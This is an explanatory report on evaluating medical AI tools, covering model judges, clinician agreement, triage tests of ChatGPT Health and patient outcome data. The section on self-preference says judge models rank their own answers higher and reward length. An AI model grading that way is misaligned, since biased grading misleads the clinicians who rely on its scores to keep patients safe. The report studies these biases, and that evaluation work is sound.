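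This would take a small part of the time Duke expects to save. One per cent of 7,200 hours is 72 hours. Physicians in the K Health study took 239 seconds to score an answer, and at that rate nurses could review about 1,080 calls in 72 hours. If each call took three times as long, they could review about 360.

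## Can a language model do the reviewing?

Nurses have time to review only a sample of calls, but a model judge could score a transcript of every one. The team puts the case, the tool's output and the rubric into one prompt and asks for a score on each criterion, usually with a reason. For the man with chest pain, the prompt would contain his message, the reply about the dentist and a criterion such as "tells the patient to get emergency care now", for which a good judge would return "not met".

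A model judge can give a different score each time it runs the same prompt, so some teams run it repeatedly and take the median, as Heerschap and colleagues did with seven runs. The team then compares the judge's scores with clinicians' scores for the same outputs, using the same statistics as for two human reviewers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies that used model judges. In 42 of them, the judge mainly scored one output at a time, and 36 used a GPT model as a judge.

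### Rubrics written for a single case

With a general rubric, the judge must work out what a good answer to each case would contain. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians decided this in advance for 823 segments of medical visits, 736 of them real. The study tested Hyperscribe, a tool that turns a recording of a visit into entries in the patient's chart.

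For each case, a clinician compared three to five versions of the note and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric, a list of criteria weighted by importance. A model scored how fully a note met each criterion, from 0 to 1, and the note's total was the weighted average as a percentage. To validate the rubric, the model scored the best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest total was above the worst note's highest.

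Clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 passed a test of whether they separated the best note from the worst. The study used 1,646 of these, two per case from different clinicians. The median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9 percentage points. This shows that a model can apply a clinician's criteria, but the gap was measured only on rubrics that had already passed the test.

OpenAI's o3 model also wrote one rubric per case from the same material, without the validation step. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50, at $100 an hour, and o3's cost about $0.02. The team used each rubric to rank ten notes per case and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means two rubrics put about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order.

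| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median score | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

For the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. But much of o3's improvement relative to clinicians comes from a ceiling effect. At least a quarter of the later notes scored 100%, and the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other than they had on earlier versions. Averaged over the versions, this drop in agreement between clinicians accounts for about two thirds of the change in the gap between o3's agreement with clinicians and their agreement with each other.

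Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to improvement in the model-written rubrics. That is hard to reconcile with their method, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, while the notes changed. Perhaps both kinds of rubric covered the faults that remained in the later notes. Some agreement was also built into the method, because the same model applied every rubric and every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on repetition.

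Hyperscribe's outputs are for clinicians, not patients. The rubrics written by o3 assess whether a note faithfully records the visit, so a faithful record of bad advice could score well. Four authors work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and paid for the clinicians' work.

The method could still suit a triage tool. At the same price, clinicians' rubrics for 300 emergency vignettes would cost about $8,900, and the team could reuse them for every new version. A model could then check whether each reply contained what the clinician asked for, which is easier than deciding what a safe reply should contain.

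### When clinicians barely agree

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested replies meant for the public. One language model played users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A second model, the judge, scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was.

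To check the judge, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of single exchanges (one message and one reply) without seeing its scores. The judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with an individual doctor's, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single doctor was 0.31. The team concluded that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.

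That standard is easy to meet when clinicians agree so little. If two reviewers each miss half of the dangerous replies, a model judge that also misses half performs at the human level but still lets half of them through. ChatGPT-5 similarly matched lay readers at grading imaging reports, but neither agreed closely with the reference grades.

The judge may be better than its correlation of 0.49 suggests. As a rough estimate, if the doctors' errors are independent, a correlation of 0.41 between two doctors means that each has a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with their shared view. The judge's correlation with that view would then be 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77, roughly the same as for the average of two doctors' ratings. That could be useful, but only if the shared view is right, and these doctors may not have been well placed to judge. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist,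 and the doctors saw each exchange without the rest of the conversation.

The sample may also have favored the judge. The team chose exchanges evenly from all ten of the judge's score levels, which probably spread its scores out more than in ordinary use. A wider spread tends to raise the judge's correlation with the doctors more than the doctors' correlation with one another. A psychiatrist who rated whole conversations agreed with the judge much more closely (ICC 0.73), but he was the study's first author and had helped design it.

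### Different judges, opposite conclusions

Two strong judges can agree closely. When Weilnhammer and colleagues rescored the conversations with a model from another company, the two judges' overall risk scores correlated at 0.91. Agreement was much lower in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which used three small open models to judge answers to simulated patients' mental health questions. The judges marked whether each answer advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting tests or seeing a specialist, and their average kappa was 0.118.

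| Judges compared | Managing at home: agreement, kappa | Tests or a specialist: agreement, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31%, 0.00 | 98%, 0.00 |
| Llama and Qwen | 25%, 0.00 | 96%, 0.00 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 79%, 0.48 | 96%, 0.38 |

Llama marked nearly every answer as advising home management, so its marks barely distinguished one answer from another. Agreement in the last column is high only because each of the three judges rarely marked an answer as advising tests or a specialist.

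The choice of judge even reversed a finding about bias. Liu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot treats patients differently depending on how they write. OLMo's ratings showed that patients who gave few details were advised to see a clinician more often than patients who gave many, while Qwen's ratings of the same answers showed the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant. The large sample made each result precise, but it could not correct for a judge's errors.

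These judges had only 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results are weak evidence of how well today's strongest models agree. Afrasyab found much better agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65) among four newer models that judged whether replies dealt properly with missing information. Even so, the share of one model's replies that passed differed by up to about 20 percentage points depending on the judge.

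### Using a judge to choose what people read

A hospital could use a language model judge to score every output and send the doubtful ones to clinicians. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are dangerous, and the judge flags 90% of those and 10% of the safe ones. Clinicians would then read 1,080 outputs and, if they recognised every dangerous one they read, find 90. A random sample of the same size would contain about 11 dangerous outputs.

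Language model judges probably come closest to matching human reviewers on narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges did tasks such as extracting the diagnoses from a reply and finding a given diagnosis's position in the list. A clinician checked the judges' work and found that at least 95% of the items they extracted were correct. Among the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, judges' agreement with people was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but fell as low as 0.47 for complex reasoning.

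Finding what an answer leaves out is harder. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges to screen for incomplete answers to patients' questions. The chance that a judge would rate a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90–92% of all the answers, so choosing answers at random would have worked about as well.

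Judges that reached the same verdict as a clinician often did so for a different reason. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time, according to another model that compared their explanations. In one case, the clinician wanted the answer to warn a pregnant woman about weights that could drop on her abdomen. The judge's explanation was that the answer lacked a list of conditions that would make weightlifting unsafe. If a team used the judge's comments to rewrite the answer, the clinician's warning would still be missing.

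The strongest judge in that study was GPT-5 Mini, so current models may do better. Afrasyab's results suggest a more useful screen, though they cover only 50 replies. If replies had skipped human review only when all four judges approved them, clinicians would have read 19 of the 50 (38%). Those 19 included two thirds of the replies that each of the two clinicians rejected (16 of 24 for the stricter clinician and 10 of 15 for the other). This screen would save time in a review of minor faults, but it would protect patients poorly from missed emergencies.

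### Shared errors and a taste for long answers

The judge in a screen can fail on the same outputs as the tool. Li and colleagues argue that a judge from the same model family as the tool is likely to share its gaps in knowledge. If neither model recognises a dangerous drug interaction, the tool leaves out the warning and the judge approves the answer. Comparing the judge with another model from that family would not reveal the error, because the two would agree.

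Language models also tend to favour their own writing when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from clinicians and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the models' names were hidden. Removing the rubric made no clear difference (1.26 places). The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

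The study doesn't show which judge was right, because physicians had not finished their own review of the answers. But self-preference can change a decision about a tool. In Afrasyab's test, GPT-5.5 labelled 14% of its own replies overconfident, compared with 30% for the three other judges. The gap was partly because GPT-5.5 gave lenient ratings to every model.

Evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker. Ansari and colleagues found a family effect of 1.27 places, but that average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that judges were lenient towards the same model, but not towards its family in general.

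Adding judges doesn't reliably solve these problems. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared how three leading models and 149 physicians judged answers written for physicians. The models and physicians generally agreed on the best of four tools but not on the order of the rest. Rank correlation (tau) with the physicians' ranking ranged from −0.20 to 0.47 for single models and was −0.07 for the three combined. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no panel of judges that clearly beat the best single judge. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), however, a panel of models matched experts' scores better than a second group of people did, although that group had rescored only 30 cases.

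Language-model judges can also be weak at assessing tone and clarity. In the SAFE-Triage study, the judge's scores for the rule-augmented tool's fluency and relevance barely correlated with the clinicians' (0.01 and 0.03). *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, describes polite, constructive replies that the judge gave full marks but people scored very differently. Length can also affect a judge's rankings. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may contain more useful facts, but a judge that rewards length could favour replies that leave urgent advice, such as "call an ambulance", until the last paragraph.

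### Checking a judge on the team's own outputs

Many research teams do little to validate their language-model judges. Of the 49 studies in the review by Li and colleagues, 13 involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three. Only 13 tested for any kind of bias.

A hospital would first set the judge's model, prompt and rubric. At least two clinicians would then score a varied set of the tool's own outputs without seeing the judge's scores. The team could use some of these outputs to improve the prompt but should keep the rest for a final test, because a prompt will look better on the outputs used to tune it than on new ones.

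*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion, since a judge may be good at checking facts but poor at judging tone. For safety, the most useful figure is the share of dangerous outputs that the judge flags. If it flags 45 of 50 dangerous outputs, the estimate is 90%, with an interval of 78% to 97%. The team may need to create some of these outputs by adding faults to good replies.

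Those faults should include subtle ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their judge on replies that a chatbot had written to be either very safe or very harmful, and it told them apart almost perfectly. Real failures are often less obvious, such as an otherwise sensible reply that leaves out one warning sign. The team can also pad a reply with harmless sentences to see whether the judge scores it higher, and compare the judge with one from another company.

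Repeating the same prompt is a useful check, but consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small LLM judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's scores.

Once the judge is in use, clinicians still need to read a random sample of the outputs it passes. In the earlier example, the judge passes 8,920 outputs, of which ten are dangerous. If clinicians read 300 of these and find no dangerous ones, the upper limit on the dangerous share is still 1%, or about 89 outputs. The team should repeat the validation whenever the tool or the judge changes.

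## Do good scores mean that patients will be safe?

A model judge could match clinicians' scores perfectly and still be a poor guide to safety if those scores don't predict what happens to patients. Suppose two reviewers read 100 outputs and mark the same five as unsafe, which is perfect agreement (a kappa of 1). The hospital then follows the 100 patients and finds that the advice harmed ten of them, including eight whose outputs neither reviewer had marked unsafe. Reviewers can miss the same harmful outputs when they read the same incomplete conversation, as in the SAFE-Triage case where the simulated patient with back pain never confirmed his leg weakness.

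A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts a later outcome. Poor agreement between reviewers limits it, because the correlation between a score and an outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If a single reviewer's scores have a reliability (ICC) of 0.3, the highest possible correlation is √0.3, or about 0.55. Better agreement raises that maximum, but the actual correlation could still be zero.

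### People using chatbots in the Oxford study

Patients can also come to harm after a chatbot gives good advice if they misunderstand it or don't follow it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured how much these problems reduce the benefit of good advice. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

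Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

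| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, but the group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

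The conversations show that important information often didn't reach the models. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with people. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important facts, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

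The second loss was larger. A relevant condition appeared in 69% of the conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers, so at least half of the correct suggestions went unused. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from the chatbot's suggestions. A reviewer who scored only the transcript could give full marks for a correct suggestion that the user ignored.

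The drop from 95% to below 34.5% may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, so a model that listed several would have had a better chance than participants, who listed only 1.33 on average. The results for level of care don't have this bias because each answer was a single option, and the drop was smaller, from an average of 56.3% to below 44.2%. The models alone also chose the wrong level 44% of the time, so better communication wouldn't have prevented every error.

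The participants weren't ill. Unlike real patients, they had a written description of the symptoms in front of them, but they also had less reason to think hard about the answer, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

### Simulated patients and newer models

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for people. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level or none did.

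The simulations also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. For level of care, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for conditions there was no relationship. This is a problem for tests such as SAFE-Triage, which relied on a cooperative simulated patient, because reviewers can score such a conversation accurately and still learn little about the conversations that real patients will have.

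The three models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would also do better. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with human participants and current models.

Newer models might change the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected 720 free-text answers from six models of early 2026, and 37% of the answers included at least one question for the patient. Such questions should help with the facts that people leave out. But in 60% of the answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have. For instance, an answer might tell the patient to go to an emergency department if their blood sugar was above a certain level. The patient then has to check, remember the threshold and act on it, which gives them more chances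 to go wrong after a good answer.

In response to the Oxford results, Flashman (2026) asks in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* whether Britain's health service should teach people to use chatbots more safely. Teaching people which facts to mention could reduce the first loss. Reducing the second probably depends more on the chatbot's design, such as having it end with one clear instruction instead of a list of possibilities.

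### The ChatGPT Health test and its critics

The best-known recent warning about triage chatbots comes from a test without any users. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Their supplementary data show that 28 of the 33 were about one asthma case and the other five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

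One of the journal's reviewers questioned whether so few emergencies could support such a major claim. The team then tested four textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for all four. The table shows how many responses undertriaged each case.

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
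| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six illnesses, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often the tool would fail in real emergencies, because the rate depends heavily on which illnesses are tested. The more useful finding is that the tool recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but sometimes undertriaged patients who were getting worse but still looked fairly well. In the ketoacidosis case, it undertriaged only when it had test results, and it described some of the normal results as reassuring.

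Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, any obstacle to getting care, and whether the message contained an anchoring statement (one that might lead the tool to underestimate or overestimate the urgency). The same journal reviewer pointed out in the published reviews that most of these variations hardly affected the advice, so the 960 responses in the main test amounted to far fewer than 960 independent tests. The exception was the anchoring statement, which raised the share of borderline cases with shifted advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. Real patients often have their own explanation for their symptoms, like the man who blamed his chest pain on his teeth.

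The reviewers also objected that the prompts were unlike real patients' messages and that the tool had to pick one of four letters. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that standardised messages let them isolate the effect of each variation. They added that real messages would be less complete and less clear, so the tool's true error rate was probably at least as high as the one they measured.

The retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues gives that reply limited support. When the team rewrote all 60 vignettes as patients might phrase them, while still asking for a letter as the answer, accuracy rose slightly, from 81.8% to 84.4%. But the rewrites kept every fact, and the Oxford participants often left facts out, so the true error rate could still be higher.

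The retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safer than the first team reported, either. It used other models through their programming interfaces, and *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) explains that the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model can differ between such an interface, ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health. A retest of the underlying model would therefore miss a faulty safeguard in ChatGPT Health, and one safeguard was unreliable in the original test. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the tool a vignette about a patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method. The tool's crisis message appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no test results, and in none of 16 when it did. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, the message appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

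The retest found 17% undertriage with the original prompts, but that figure covers only the plain version of each vignette. It should be compared with ChatGPT Health's results on those same versions, where ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of four emergencies. All eight errors in the retest's 48 responses were on the asthma case without test results.

The physicians may also have agreed on the wrong answer in that case. The three who settled on the reference answers classed the asthma attack as an emergency, but a physician with emergency experience who checked part of the retest disagreed. When this physician reviewed 15 difficult answers again, they chose an urgency within the accepted range for only six. Finding out which view is safer would require following patients with similar attacks and counting how many get worse before they are seen the next day, because polling more doctors would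 show only which view is more popular.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a later test, reports that the chatbots detected emergencies well but tended to overtriage rather than undertriage. Language models wrote the messages, so the study doesn't show what people would have typed or done. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, comments on both *Nature Medicine* studies and argues that the real test will be how these tools perform in real-world triage.

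### Doctors who missed planted errors

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a tool's mistakes before they reach a patient. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care doctors, who each handled 18 simulated patient messages with replies drafted by AI. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of these errors on average, and only one doctor addressed all four.

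At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, so no single obscure error explains the result. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

If doctors catch a third of dangerous drafts in practice, about 67 of every 100 dangerous drafts will still reach patients. A second doctor who reads every draft independently would reduce that to about 44, but more would get through if both doctors tend to overlook the same errors. A low catch rate also weakens tests before release. If reviewers notice only a third of dangerous outputs, finding none among 300 supports an upper limit of 3% on the rate of dangerous outputs, compared with 1% if reviewers noticed every one.

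Rare errors are probably harder to catch than those in the simulation, where 4 of the 18 drafts had an error. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, a doctor who checks 20 a day will see one about every 50 working days, after approving hundreds of good ones.

Reviewers scoring outputs before release may miss fewer errors than the doctors in the simulation did. The doctors were trying to answer messages, whereas reviewers with a rubric are looking for faults and may have a specific question about each one. The simulation was also small, with 20 doctors from one hospital system and four errors. It more closely resembles the first stage of a staged release, when a clinician approves each output as part of a day's work. A hospital could measure how often its own clinicians catch errors by occasionally adding a faulty draft that the system won't let anyone send.

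Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a real online patient portal, where AI drafts also contained errors and unnecessary details, leaving doctors with more to edit.

### Do scores before release predict anything later?

None of the studies discussed so far compares the scores a tool received before release with what later happened to the patients who used it. Such a study may exist, but the closest available studies test only parts of the link between scores and patient outcomes.

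Good ratings of AI-drafted replies have not reliably led clinicians to use them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of AI drafts. Reviewers often rated the drafts as highly as clinicians' own replies, or higher. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. An edit can be a matter of taste, so this isn't evidence of harm, but the ratings clearly didn't capture something that mattered to the clinicians sending the messages.

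Agreement can also fall when a tool starts a new task, as it did when Doctronic's tool moved from urgent care treatment plans to prescription renewals. The earlier figure may still have been accurate for urgent care, but it was a poor predictor of agreement on renewals.

Studies of live tools usually don't record what happened to patients afterwards. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a free symptom checker, in 2025. Its records include the urgency level each user received and what users said they intended to do next. But the checker isn't attached to a health system, so its records alone can't show whether someone advised to stay at home was in hospital two days later. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on whether people follow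 a chatbot's advice had the same limitation, because they mostly measured intentions.

According to Xi's (2026) summary in *2 Minute Medicine*, Cotte and colleagues studied both patients' intentions and the care they received after using a symptom tool. They found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care. The AMIE study also checked patients' records for their final diagnoses. A team could use either approach to test reviewers' scores if the reviewers had scored the same conversations without knowing the outcomes.

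### Follow-up data that would test the link

Unlike a public website, a hospital that releases its own tool can connect patients' conversations to their medical records. Four kinds of data would be useful, though each misses something different.

| Follow-up data | What it could reveal | What it could miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Patients who needed emergency care soon after the tool advised waiting | Patients who went to another hospital, and those who correctly came back when they got worse |
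| Delayed diagnoses | Time lost between the first conversation and a diagnosis such as a heart attack or cancer | Delays with other causes, such as a long wait for a scan |
| Complaints | Problems that no reviewer thought to look for | Patients who never learned that the advice was wrong |
| Repeat review of live samples | A fall in quality after an update or among new kinds of patients | Dangers that reviewers also missed before release |

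A hospital could test whether scores predict return visits by having reviewers score a sample of live outputs, then comparing how often patients returned after good and poor scores. Suppose 2% of patients who received well-scored advice needed emergency care within a week, compared with 4% of those whose advice scored poorly. If one output in ten scored poorly, the hospital would need about 8,000 scored outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

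Starting with patients who were harmed takes far less reading. The hospital could find patients with a delayed diagnosis who had used the tool, match each with a similar patient who had no delay, and give reviewers both conversations without saying which patient had the delay. If reviewers marked 40% of the first group's conversations as problematic and 20% of the second's, about 80 conversations in each group would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hiding the outcome is essential because advice is more likely to look careless to someone who knows that the patient later had a heart attack.

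Both methods have trouble with outputs that a clinician corrected. Those patients never received the original advice, so a low score followed by a good outcome could mean that the reviewer was wrong or that the correction worked. The second stage of Utah's schedule, in which physicians review each renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, avoids part of this problem. But a physician who spots a dangerous renewal still has to intervene, which makes outcomes after low scores better than they would have been. The hospital should record every intervention and analyse those cases separately.

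Reviewers may become stricter or more lenient over time, so repeat reviews need a way to check for this. A team could mix some outputs from before release into each live sample, without labelling them. If the old outputs get the same scores as before and the new ones score lower, the tool or its patients have probably changed. If both score lower, the reviewers have probably become stricter.
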